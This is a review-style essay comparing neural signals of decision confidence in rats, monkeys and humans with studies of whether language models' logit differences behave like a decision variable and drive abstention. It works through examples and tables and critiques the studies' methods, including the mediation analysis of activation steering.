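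Difficulty could also have caused both the intermediate firing and the choice of the certain reward. To test this, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to each strength and direction of motion. The remaining random variation still predicted whether the monkey would take the certain reward, even when they repeated exactly the same pattern of dots. A single neuron had only a small effect on the odds, as expected if the decision depends on thousands of them.

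Newer recordings support the idea that these neurons carry information about accuracy. Zylberberg and Shadlen analysed eight sessions with simultaneous recordings from 54 to 203 neurons. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the monkey's choice was correct from a tenth of a second of activity just before the eye movement. It reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for a classifier that used only eye position. Its predictions also varied with motion strength and response time much as people's confidence does in a similar task. But the classifier was trained on choices already labelled correct or incorrect, so a brain area that reads these neurons would have to learn how much weight to give each one, perhaps from rewards.

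Both signals are present in LIP, but either could begin elsewhere. In *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026) recorded from three connected brain regions while monkeys sorted directions of motion into categories. Signals for the category appeared first in the frontal eye field, a region at the front of the brain that helps control where the eyes look, and last in LIP. The experiment did not measure confidence, but if LIP receives information about the choice from elsewhere, it may receive information about confidence in the same way.

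### The pulvinar

Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, found a different pattern in the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus. Most of the responses they recorded did not depend on what the monkey perceived. In a task that let the monkeys opt out, the responses were weaker when they did. Silencing the pulvinar made the monkeys opt out more often without making them worse at categorising what they saw.

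Lak and colleagues point out that the silencing result in monkeys could have explanations other than a change in confidence. The drug might have made the monkeys less attentive or less willing to take risks. For example, a monkey that used to answer whenever its confidence was above 0.7, but now requires 0.8, will opt out more often even if its confidence has not changed. The rats' waiting times are better evidence, because a general change in caution would have moved them all in one direction. After silencing, the waits after correct choices and the waits after errors moved towards each other.

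### First-order and second-order accounts

The LIP results suggest that the brain derives confidence from the same evidence that produced the choice. The silencing experiments seem to suggest a separate system that evaluates the choice. In *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) describe both possibilities in one mathematical framework.

Their first-order model is the single-reading model of the odour task, in which confidence can never fall below 0.5. A variant adds evidence that arrives after the choice, so the observer can realise it has made a mistake.

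In the second-order model, there are two readings. One produces the choice, and the other, $x$, is available for judging it. The two are usually correlated, because they come from the same stimulus and may share some of the same noise. The part of the observer that judges the choice cannot see the first reading, but it knows which option the observer chose and has to work out how likely that choice is to be right. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's decision. If the dots are equally likely to move right or left, confidence in a choice of "right" is

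$$C=\frac{P(x\mid \text{right})\,P(\text{chose right}\mid x,\text{right})}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\{\text{right},\,\text{left}\}}P(x\mid k)\,P(\text{chose right}\mid x,k)}$$

Suppose that each reading averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in the two readings has a correlation of 0.5. The observer chooses "right", but $x$ is −1. This value is 0.135 times as likely if the dots moved right as if they moved left. Given this $x$, the probability that the observer would have chosen "right" is 0.50 if the dots moved right and 0.124 if they moved left. Multiplying these probabilities by the relative likelihoods of $x$ (0.135 and 1) gives 0.068 for right and 0.124 for left, so confidence in the choice is 0.068/(0.068 + 0.124), or about 0.35.

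| Second reading, $x$ | Probability of "right" from $x$ alone | Confidence after choosing "right" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the second-order model, the choice itself counts as evidence. When $x$ favours neither side, the observer should still be 72% confident, because it knows that its choices are usually right. If the two readings are identical, the choice adds no information beyond $x$, so the first-order model is a special case of the second-order one.

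The calculation also requires the observer to know how noisy its two readings are and how closely they are related. In a later review, Fleming argues that people judge their decisions using a model of their own minds, and that errors in this model help explain why their confidence sometimes does not match their performance.

### What the evidence favours

The recordings from LIP fit the first-order account well. Activity in the same neurons reflected the choice and predicted the bet, and random variation in that activity affected the bet as expected if choice and confidence share a signal. When Fetsch and colleagues passed weak electrical currents through monkeys' motion-sensitive neurons, choices and confidence also mostly shifted together.

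People's ability to notice their own mistakes is harder to explain with the simplest first-order model. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets about 20 centimetres away. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, but people sometimes changed direction mid-movement, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. They must have been using evidence that had reached the eye but had not yet affected their initial choice. This rules out a model that uses a single reading of the evidence, fixed at the moment of choice, but not the first-order variant in which evidence continues to arrive after the choice.

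Fleming and Daw point to a change in the brain's electrical activity, measurable at the scalp, that appears around the time a person makes a wrong response. They take this and other findings to mean that the brain keeps the evidence for choices and for confidence at least partly separate. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* provides further evidence from people who watched a long series of striped patterns. They tended to decide before the series ended but kept following the evidence to judge their confidence, and some of the brain activity related to confidence was separable from the activity behind the decision.

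To detect a mistake, though, the observer needs information that did not go into the choice, which could come from a separate pathway or from later evidence in the same one. A noisy copy of the reading that produced the choice is not enough. If $x$ is such a copy, it may point weakly to the left after the observer chooses "right". The original reading must have pointed right, because it produced the choice, so the disagreement can only come from noise in the copying. An observer that reasons correctly should become less confident, but should never conclude that "left" is more likely.

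### Computing confidence and reporting it

The silencing experiments are often the main reason for believing in a separate confidence system, but they show less than they seem to. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex could leave the computation of confidence intact and prevent the result from reaching the systems that control waiting. Similarly, a car with a broken fuel gauge runs normally and the sensor in its tank still measures the fuel, but the driver no longer knows when to stop for petrol.

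Waiting times can't show whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence or only passes it on. In either case, silencing the region degrades the confidence signal, so accuracy stays the same but waiting times become a poorer guide to accuracy. A second-order computation doesn't need its own brain region either. In Fleming and Daw's framework, the second reading can come from a parallel pathway, from the same neurons at a later time, or from a noisy copy of the first reading.

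Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together, in the regions that make perceptual decisions, and then relays confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Kiani and Shadlen likewise suggested, in a University of Washington release, that the parietal cortex passes its estimate of certainty to areas that anticipate reward. On this view, the rat and monkey results do not conflict, because they come from different stages of the same process. Lak and colleagues still call the orbitofrontal cortex's role "second-order and metacognitive", which fits how that region uses confidence better than how they think the brain computes it.

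The timing of an intervention can help separate the stages. Cai and colleagues applied brief magnetic pulses to part of the prefrontal cortex in two monkeys that showed their confidence by how long they waited. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared left their accuracy and average wait unchanged, but largely removed the link between waiting and being right. An extra second of waiting went with almost no change in the odds of being right, compared with a clear increase under sham stimulation. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the choice had no such effect.

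The region therefore seems to contribute to confidence while the monkey is still judging the picture, and not when it uses that confidence to decide how long to wait. This is evidence against a system that produces confidence only after the choice. But the pulse did not affect the choice, so the process that produces confidence must be at least partly separate from the one that produces the choice, even if they happen at the same time.

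A more direct test would be to silence the orbitofrontal cortex while recording from the regions that make the choice. Suppose the animal's waiting times no longer predicted which choices were correct, but activity in those regions still did, as well as before and in a form that other regions could use. The orbitofrontal cortex would then probably be passing the confidence signal on. If the activity also became less predictive, the orbitofrontal cortex would have to be contributing to the signal itself, perhaps by sending information back to those regions.

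## Whether a language model's answer scores behave like a decision variable

Neuroscientists have to search the brain for a signal that tracks confidence. In a language model, the logits are an obvious candidate, and anyone who runs the model can read them. For a question with two possible answers, the answer-logit difference (LD) is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Its sign gives the model's choice, and its size, |LD|, gives the strength of the preference. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether LD behaves like a noisy reading of the evidence, as the decision variable does in the odour task.

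### Why calibration does not settle the question

A score can predict well which answers are right without reflecting the evidence behind any particular choice. Suppose a model compares pairs of images at three equally common levels of difficulty and is right on 60%, 80% and 98% of them. Its confidence depends only on how hard each comparison looks, and is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.98 at the three levels. The expected calibration error is then 0 and the AUROC is 0.76. But among comparisons of equal difficulty, right and wrong answers get the same score, and the score for wrong answers rises as the comparisons get easier.

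Kumaran and colleagues therefore looked for four signatures. As the stimulus favours answer A more strongly, the model should choose A more often, and LD should move steadily towards A. As in the human experiments, |LD| should also predict correctness at any fixed stimulus strength and show the folded X. The score in the example could pass the first two tests but would fail the last two. The researchers did not test the prediction of 0.75 for neutral stimuli.

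### Different images in place of noise

A rat's perception of the same odor mixture varies from one sniff to the next, but a language model computes the same logits each time it receives the same image. Each image therefore has one fixed answer and one fixed |LD|, so the last two signatures would be impossible to test without some other source of variation.

Kumaran and colleagues introduced the variation by making many images at each stimulus strength, varying only details that didn't affect the right answer. Researchers do much the same in moving-dot experiments with monkeys, where they fix the share of dots that move together but put the dots in new positions on every trial.

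The model did three tasks. In the contrast task, it saw two patches of random visual noise side by side and said which had the higher contrast. Every patch had a new random pattern, rescaled to exactly the intended contrast. In the size task, the model saw two circles, one above the other, and answered ABOVE or BELOW to say which was larger. The researchers shifted each circle at random by up to 6 pixels. In the shape task, the model judged whether a square with rounded corners was more ANGULAR or more ROUND. The shape's size and position varied slightly.

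The mathematics of the folded X does not depend on the source of the variation, as long as it scatters LD suitably around the average for each stimulus strength, but the source does affect what the result means. A rat's noise changes from one sniff to the next and is specific to that rat, whereas an image that misleads a model will mislead it every time and may mislead other models too. |LD| could then partly reflect how hard an image is for models in general. This is a real possibility, because *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) cites work finding that shared difficulty drives the confidence of language models, and that much of the information about correctness in their internal activity is shared with other models.

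Researchers could check this by giving the same images to two models. If one model's |LD| predicted the other's mistakes nearly as well as its own, most of the variation would come from the images. Kumaran and colleagues analysed each model separately, so it is still unclear how much comes from the model.

### Results for contrast, size and shape

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that accepts images, showed all four signatures in all three tasks. In the contrast task, its LD rose steadily as the right-hand patch gained contrast relative to the left. |LD| predicted correctness better than the contrast difference did (AUROC 0.907 versus 0.864), and combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.926. When the contrast difference grew by 0.1, on a scale that ran to about 0.4, the average |LD| rose by 0.81 on correct trials (slope +8.08) and fell by 0.11 on errors (slope −1.11).

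The table gives slopes for Qwen and three Google models. The last column shows how biased each model's choices were towards one answer. This bias is the shift in the model's boundary between the two answers, divided by the range of stimuli over which the model goes from choosing an answer 25% of the time to 75% of the time.

| Model and task | Slope on correct trials | Slope on errors | Bias relative to range |
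|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, size | +7.21 | −3.70 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | +48.7 | about 0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | +58.8 | −34.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | +150.9 | −34.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 | 0.8 |

Only the signs of the slopes are comparable between rows, because the tasks measure strength in different units and the models' logits have different ranges. Qwen also showed the folded X for shape, and Gemma 3 showed it for size, although Gemma 3 was right on only 61% of the size trials.

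Gemma 3's flat line for errors in the contrast task was the only departure from the folded X. Kumaran and colleagues treat it as neutral. This is defensible because an observer can compute its confidence correctly and still show a flat line if its noise has thick tails, or if it has a moderately good sense of how strong each stimulus is. But the test is hard to fail if a falling line counts as support and a flat line counts as neutral.

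The researchers left out Gemma 4's size task because the model was right only 50.9% of the time and mostly gave the same answer. Gemma 3 was also strongly biased in this task, but for that model they added an analysis that measured stimulus strength from the model's own boundary. They could have tried this analysis for Gemma 4 too.

LD looks like a poor readout in one case, Gemma 4 on shape, even though the folded X is present. In the single-reading model, distance from the boundary and stimulus strength should predict correctness equally well when the strengths follow a bell curve or are spread evenly over a wide range. The two were nearly equal for Gemma 4 on contrast, with AUROCs of 0.958 for |LD| and 0.952 for strength, but on shape |LD| reached only 0.815, compared with 0.908 for strength. This may be because Gemma 4's logits use a different scale for each answer, so that an |LD| of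 5 indicates a different level of confidence for ROUND than for ANGULAR. |LD| would then fail to rank the answers correctly from doubtful to sure, even though LD could still rank the stimuli correctly from angular to round.

### How a bias can produce the folded X

A strong bias can produce the last two signatures without any noise. In the size task, Qwen tended to avoid the answer BELOW, and the lower circle had to be larger by about 0.08 on the task's scale before the model chose the two answers equally often. Imagine a model with this bias and no noise, whose LD is proportional to the true difference minus 0.08:

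| Larger circle | True difference | Difference minus 0.08 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 0.02 | −0.06 | ABOVE (wrong) |
| Below | 0.06 | −0.02 | ABOVE (wrong) |
| Above | −0.02 | −0.10 | ABOVE (right) |
| Above | −0.06 | −0.14 | ABOVE (right) |

As the difference in size between the circles grows, |LD| rises on correct trials and falls on errors. At each size difference, |LD| is also larger on correct trials than on errors. An experimenter would find both signatures, although nothing in this model varies from one image to the next.

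Qwen's choices in the size task varied between images, so bias cannot be the whole explanation. But the shift was nearly as large as the range over which the model changed its answer, so bias probably made the fall on errors steeper. The same concern applies to Gemma 4 and Gemini in the contrast task, but Gemma 3's flat line came from a task in which its bias was small.

The shape results have little bias, partly because the researchers defined stimulus strength by each model's own boundary. On a scale from 0 for a square to 1 for a circle, they put the boundary at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3. A shape at 0.5 therefore counts as angular for Qwen and round for Gemma 3, and an "error" is a departure from the model's usual answer. This is a reasonable way to study a decision variable, but it does not show that |LD| tracks correctness in the ordinary sense. Qwen's contrast result is the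 most convincing of the perceptual results because the task has an objective right answer, the bias is modest, and the line for errors falls.

### Reading a model that reasons first

Gemini Flash 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes its confidence harder to measure. Its preference between the two answer letters is not well defined until it is about to answer. Once it has written that the right-hand patch has the higher contrast, the next letter is almost certain, so |LD| is close to its maximum whether the judgement was easy or hard.

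Kumaran and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning at 90% of its length, asked the model to answer from the truncated reasoning, and read the logits for that answer. Accuracy at the cut did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. They gave Gemini only one of the three perceptual tasks, the contrast task. On that task, |LD| predicted correctness among images of similar strength and showed the folded X.

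The method has weaknesses, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, and some chains of reasoning may already contain the conclusion before the cut. The fall on errors was steeper than the rise on correct trials. This should not happen in an unbiased single-reading model, but Gemini's bias, or a ceiling on |LD| for easy images, could explain it. Researchers could take readings at several points in the reasoning to see whether LD builds up gradually, as the running total does in the drift-diffusion model.

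### City populations

The next task was to pick which of two cities has more people. It adapts the earlier task in which people compared the populations of countries. An experimenter can look up the cities' populations, but not how well the model has learned them.

Qwen answered 50,000 such questions and was right on 61.8%. The true population ratio poorly predicted its individual choices, though LD followed the ratio on average. Both of the stricter signatures appeared. For every doubling of the ratio between the populations, |LD| rose by 0.304 on correct trials and fell by 0.145 on errors. Gemma 3, which was given every pair in both orders, was right on 60.5%, and its slopes were +0.678 on correct trials and −0.589 on errors.

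|LD| still did a poor job of separating Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. This looks like a failure of confidence, but the single-reading model predicts it. If the population ratios follow a bell curve, an unbiased observer that is right 61.8% of the time should have an AUROC of about 0.60, because most of its readings are too weak to justify much confidence. A signal can therefore pass every test and be of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

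Kumaran and colleagues contrast a readout of the evidence with a heuristic score, which includes irrelevant information or combines relevant information differently from an ideal observer. They argue that heuristic scores should not generally show the last two signatures. But irrelevant information can act like noise. For example, if a model just favours the city name that was more common in its training data, its score would be the logarithm of the population ratio plus an error that reflects tourism, history and the languages in the data. If that error has a bell-curve distribution and is unrelated to the ratio, the score has the form "stimulus strength plus noise", and all four signatures follow.

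The same objection applies to a thought experiment in their paper. A model has to choose which of two items appeared more often during an experiment, but it cannot separate those appearances from familiarity it acquired earlier. Kumaran and colleagues correctly conclude that the signatures "need not hold", but they could easily hold. If the earlier familiarity and the noise follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, they act together like a single source of noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, and an experimenter would still see the folded X.

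The perceptual tasks themselves depend on this effect, since irrelevant details of the images make LD vary. The signatures therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. They suggest that one graded quantity, which follows the evidence on average, determines both the choice and |LD|, but they do not show that this quantity contains only relevant evidence. For cities, a more direct test would use pairs in which the smaller city is more famous. A model that relies on fame would get these wrong, and its confidence in the wrong answers would increase with the difference in fame.

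### Blurred scenes

Kumaran and colleagues also tried a task with no simple scale of evidence. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of coloured objects with questions about them. Some questions were about whether the scene contained equal numbers of two kinds of object, and others were about whether a certain object was present. The researchers made the questions harder by blurring the images.

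Blur removes information without favouring either answer, unlike a contrast difference, so the first two signatures do not apply. The third held in all four sets of results, where |LD| and the amount of blur together predicted correctness better than the amount of blur alone. None of the results showed the falling line on errors.

| Model and question | Accuracy | Gain in AUROC from adding \|LD\| to blur | Slope on correct trials | Slope on errors |
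|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, equal numbers | 73.8% | 0.060 | +0.346 | +0.059 |
| Gemini, equal numbers | 73.4% | 0.072 | +1.180 | −0.089 |
| Qwen, object present | 76.1% | 0.050 | +1.218 | +0.019 |
| Gemini, object present | 72.1% | 0.029 | +0.623 | +0.136 |

A positive slope means that |LD| was larger in clearer images. The paper describes the slopes on errors as never negative, but the slope it reports for Gemini on equal numbers is slightly below zero. All four slopes on errors are small compared with those on correct trials.

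Qwen's results are weaker evidence than they seem, even for the third signature. Because Qwen strongly favoured "yes", the researchers analysed only questions whose right answer was "yes" or "equal", so every "yes" was correct and every "no" was an error. Suppose a model ignored the image and its LD varied around a mean of +1 in favour of "yes", with a standard deviation of 1. It would be right on 84% of these questions, on 73% of those with an |LD| of 0.5, and on 98% of those with an |LD| of 2. Its |LD| would therefore predict correctness even though it used nothing from the image. Qwen did use the images, because its accuracy changed with blur, but the analysis cannot separate its preference for "yes" from its confidence.

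Gemini showed no comparable preference, and the researchers kept its questions with either answer. |LD| still added information after they accounted for the number of objects, the variety of colours and how crowded the scene was. The evidence for confidence in complex scenes therefore comes mainly from Gemini.

### Whether the missing pattern counts against the account

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the results from the blurred scenes neither confirm nor contradict the account. The folded X follows from a model of how evidence leads to a choice, and nobody has such a model for these questions. LD might depend on features of the scene that blur does not capture.

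Research on people partly supports them. Xue, Fung and Rahnev, in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (2026), compared two ways of making a task easier, which were moving the stimulus further from the boundary, for example by tilting a striped patch more, and making it clearer without changing its tilt. In the first experiment, with 55 participants after exclusions, more tilt produced the folded X, while higher contrast raised confidence on both correct trials and errors. A second experiment, with moving dots and 17 people, showed the same trends, but the effects on errors fell just short of statistical significance. Blur changes clarity, so people might not show a falling line in the CLEVR task either.

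In the same study, however, the researchers also trained 30 small neural networks to judge the tilt of the patches. They measured confidence as the size of the network's output, much as |LD| is the size of a difference between logits. In 29 of the 30 networks, higher contrast lowered confidence on errors. A change in clarity can therefore produce the folded X in an artificial network, at least when the task has a single scale of evidence. If the pattern is missing in CLEVR, the change in clarity alone does not explain why.

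A model that takes proper account of blur should, if anything, show a rising line. An observer that ignores blur and uses only the raw evidence would be more likely to show a falling one. A flat line could come from something in between, or from a mixture of questions that behave differently. Every possible slope is compatible with some correct way of computing confidence, so while the evidence axis is unknown, the slope on errors cannot refute the account, and a falling slope could not have supported it.

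If |LD| failed to predict correctness once blur was taken into account, it could hardly be a readout of the evidence behind each choice. Kumaran and colleagues tested this and found that Gemini's |LD| did predict correctness, but many heuristic scores would too.

Calibration is a stricter test that also needs no evidence axis. If |LD| reflects the probability that an answer is right given the model's full input, then answers with the same |LD| should be equally accurate in clear and blurred images. If accuracy at a given |LD| drops as blur increases, |LD| does not fully account for the blur. Kumaran and colleagues report how much |LD| improves predictions of accuracy based on blur, but this test requires measuring how much blur improves predictions based on |LD|.

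Another test compares how much confidence varies on right and wrong answers. Under the single-reading model, it should vary more on right answers, because most wrong readings lie just past the boundary. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured this on factual questions. Confidence varied more on right answers for Mistral and the instruction-trained Llama 3, about equally on both for Gemma 2, and more on wrong answers for the base Llama 3. The prediction is for two-choice decisions, so it applies only loosely to these questions, which have many possible answers. Still, the differences suggest that one account may not fit every language model.

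The best solution would be to vary the strength of the evidence in complex scenes. A researcher could ask whether a scene contains more red objects or more blue ones, and vary the difference between the two numbers independently of how blurred the image is. The difference would then serve as stimulus strength, and if the folded X did not appear among equally clear images, its absence would be much harder to explain away.

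### Probability or raw evidence

Even when all four signatures appear, they cannot show whether |LD| represents a probability or the raw strength of the evidence, for the same reason as in the human experiments. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that LD carries enough information to compute the probability of being correct, not that the model computes it.

To tell whether |LD| represents raw evidence or the probability of being right, researchers would have to vary the noise separately from the stimulus strength. Suppose the stimuli have a strength of 1 in either direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in clear images and 2 in poor ones. An answer based on a reading of 1 then has an 88% chance of being right in a clear image but only 62% in a poor one. If |LD| represents raw evidence, it will be the same for both images, so a given |LD| will mean lower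 accuracy in poor images. If it represents the probability, it will be smaller for the poor image, and a given |LD| will mean the same accuracy in both kinds of image.

Xue and colleagues ran a similar test on people in 2024 by telling them how hard each trial would be, and a prompt could give a language model the same information. The result may fall between the two accounts. *Modality independent or modality specific?* found that people allow for uncertainty in what they see and hear, but for every participant, models in which people scale the strength of the evidence predicted confidence better than models in which they compute a probability.

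The signatures also describe only the model's outputs. Kumaran and colleagues leave open which internal representations produce the signatures. Webb and colleagues looked inside their smaller image-classifying networks and found that choice and confidence depended on a common internal variable, even though the networks' confidence was biased. The equivalent step in a language model would be to find the internal activity that produces LD, change it, and see whether choice and confidence change together.

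## Whether confidence causes a language model to withhold an answer

An experimenter can read a language model's confidence from its logits, but the model might not use it. The same doubt arose about neurons that track a rat's chance of being right, and Lak and colleagues addressed it by silencing the brain region that contains them. Kumaran and colleagues took a similar approach in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They checked whether confidence predicts when a model declines to answer, then changed one model's internal activity to see whether that changed how often it declined.

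Their design takes from Kepecs and Mainen the idea that forming confidence and acting on it are separate stages. The model first arrives at an answer and a confidence, $C$. It then compares $C$ with a threshold, $T$:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}$$

The policy temperature, $\tau$, sets how gradually a model switches from answering to abstaining as its confidence falls. With a threshold of 0.7 and a policy temperature of 0.1, a model abstains on 73% of questions where its confidence is 0.6 and on 12% of those where it is 0.9. With the same threshold and a policy temperature of 0.02, it abstains on more than 99% of questions where its confidence is 0.6. A model can abstain more often because its confidence has fallen or because its threshold has risen, and the abstention rate alone does not show which.

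### The same questions with and without a way to decline

In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to decline. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options varied in plausibility, from an engineer to "Golden Gate". The model had to reply with a single number, and the researchers calculated its calibrated confidence from the logits for the four options.

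In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt included a warning that some "may have NO correct answer among the options" and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

The main objection to opt-out tasks is that an animal that declines a trial never shows what it would have chosen. The first phase meets this objection because a language model can face the same question twice without remembering the first time. Phase 1 therefore supplies an answer and a confidence for every question the model later declined, and the chance to decline could not have influenced either. However, the model works out its answer again in Phase 2, so it is not wagering on a choice it has already made. GPT-4o's Phase 1 answer was still the highest-scoring of the four real options in Phase 2 on only 82% of questions.

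GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%. This is a small improvement over the roughly 63.7% expected if it had abstained on the same number of questions at random. It could have reached 100% by choosing perfectly which questions to answer, because it answered only 43.4% of them in Phase 2, fewer than it had got right in Phase 1. If GPT-4o was about as accurate on that 43.4% in Phase 1 as in Phase 2, it had correctly answered roughly 60% of the questions it later declined.

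The other three models show the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy with perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 100% |

The accuracies on answered questions come from the counts of right and wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues report. The accuracies they state for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5% and 73.1%, do not match those counts. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that abstain fairly readily under this prompt.

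### How well confidence predicts abstention

To find out what the decision to abstain depends on, the researchers predicted it from Phase 1 confidence and three rival measures. The first was the question's difficulty, measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered it correctly with the options shuffled. The second was how closely text retrieved from Wikipedia matched the question, which they used as a guide to how accessible the relevant knowledge is. The third was a set of ten numbers summarising the question's topic and wording.

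For GPT-4o, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any rival predictor, so raising confidence by one standard deviation cuts the odds of abstaining by 63%. Near the middle of the range, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

The comparison with difficulty matters most because it tests the equivalent of an animal declining stimuli it has learned are hard. Once the researchers had included confidence, difficulty added little to the predictions for GPT-4o but still made a clear difference for Gemma. The other predictors were rather weak, so confidence beating them by a factor of ten is less impressive than it sounds. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, and those 320 all received a score of zero. The ten numbers describing each question captured only 23% of the variation in the fuller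 descriptions they came from.

Confidence also leaves most of GPT-4o's decisions unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. On a typical question, someone who knew only the overall rate would assign a probability of about 0.50 to GPT-4o's actual decision, and someone who also knew its confidence would assign 0.54. Random sampling of tokens cannot explain much of the unexplained part, because the researchers had GPT-4o always pick its highest-scoring option. The change of prompt probably explains some of it, since confidence in Phase 1 only approximates confidence in Phase 2.

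GPT-4o would probably have been more accurate if it had abstained strictly by calibrated confidence. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o alongside their calibration on separate questions. On the 1,000 test questions it was 0.746, close to the 0.742 that Kumaran (2026) found on 2,000 questions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.746 implies that the 434 most confident answers would have been about 82% correct. GPT-4o's actual accuracy was 69.1%, so it used only part of the information in its answer scores when deciding whether to abstain.

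Recordings from Gemma suggest that internal signals other than confidence also affect whether it abstains. The researchers trained simple classifiers on its activity just before it answered in Phase 1, when it could not abstain. This activity predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after they accounted for calibrated confidence and for verbal confidence, which also predicted abstention (AUROC 0.77). Accounting for the probabilities of all four options barely changed this result. The extra information did not seem to be further information about whether the answer was right, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open what it is.

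### Steering Gemma's confidence

Phase 2 shows a correlation, and confidence might predict abstention only because something else affects both. In Phase 3, the researchers therefore used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers recorded this list at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, just before Gemma's reply. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the vector would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question they calculated a margin:

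$$m = \text{confidence in the best answer} - \text{confidence in abstaining}$$

They then selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones, balancing how often Gemma had picked each of the four options. To get the high-confidence vector, they subtracted the average activity on the low-margin questions from the average on the high-margin questions. They reversed its sign to get the low-confidence vector. While Gemma answered 500 other questions, they added these vectors at one layer at a time, with strengths between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the residual stream.

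Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged across layers 30 to 40, the strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. These effects are large for a fairly small change in activity. Accuracy on the answered questions varied much less, from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

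The experiment shows that something in this direction affects abstention, but it is harder to say whether it is confidence. A change in the threshold for abstaining could also explain the result, as it could when the pulvinar was silenced in monkeys.

### Confidence or willingness to answer

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes. One route was a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. They measured this as the change in the margin $m$ from the same question without steering. The other route was a change in the decision rule. To measure this, they fitted curves relating Gemma's confidence in its best answer to its chance of abstaining, with and without steering, and took the difference between the curves at each question's level of confidence.

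The shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect of steering, and the change in the decision rule accounted for 26%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence and left the decision rule largely unchanged. When they added question difficulty to the analysis, confidence accounted for 71% of the effect.

On the researchers' scale, the total effect of steering was −0.82. The route through confidence contributed −0.55, the change of rule −0.22, and a direct effect outside both routes −0.32. These contributions add up to −1.09, or about 133% of the total, which the researchers explain can happen with yes-or-no outcomes. The combined 93% for the two measured routes therefore does not leave only 7% for everything else. As shares of the sum, the three contributions are about 50%, 20% and 29%.

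The more serious problem is circularity, which follows from the definitions, though no published critique seems to have raised it. Gemma picks whichever of the five options scores highest, so it abstains exactly when the margin (the best answer's score minus the score for abstaining) is negative. Shifted confidence is measured as the change in that same margin, so anyone who knows a question's original margin and how far it moved can work out whether Gemma abstained. The mediator is therefore nearly the same as the outcome, measured on a finer scale.

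Suppose that steering did nothing except make abstaining more attractive. Gemma's average confidence without steering was 0.37 in its best answer and 0.25 in abstaining, which leaves 0.38 for the other three answers. Adding 1 to the scaled logit for abstaining would give these values:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the best answer | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Confidence in abstaining | 0.25 | 0.48 |
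| Confidence in the best answer, among the four real answers only | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Gemma would now abstain, and the margin would have fallen by 0.34. The mediation analysis would count this as a loss of confidence in the answer, although the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another would not have changed. For the same reason, the strong negative correlation between the two kinds of confidence under steering (−0.89) is weak evidence. The five probabilities must add up to 1, so when one rises the others tend to fall.

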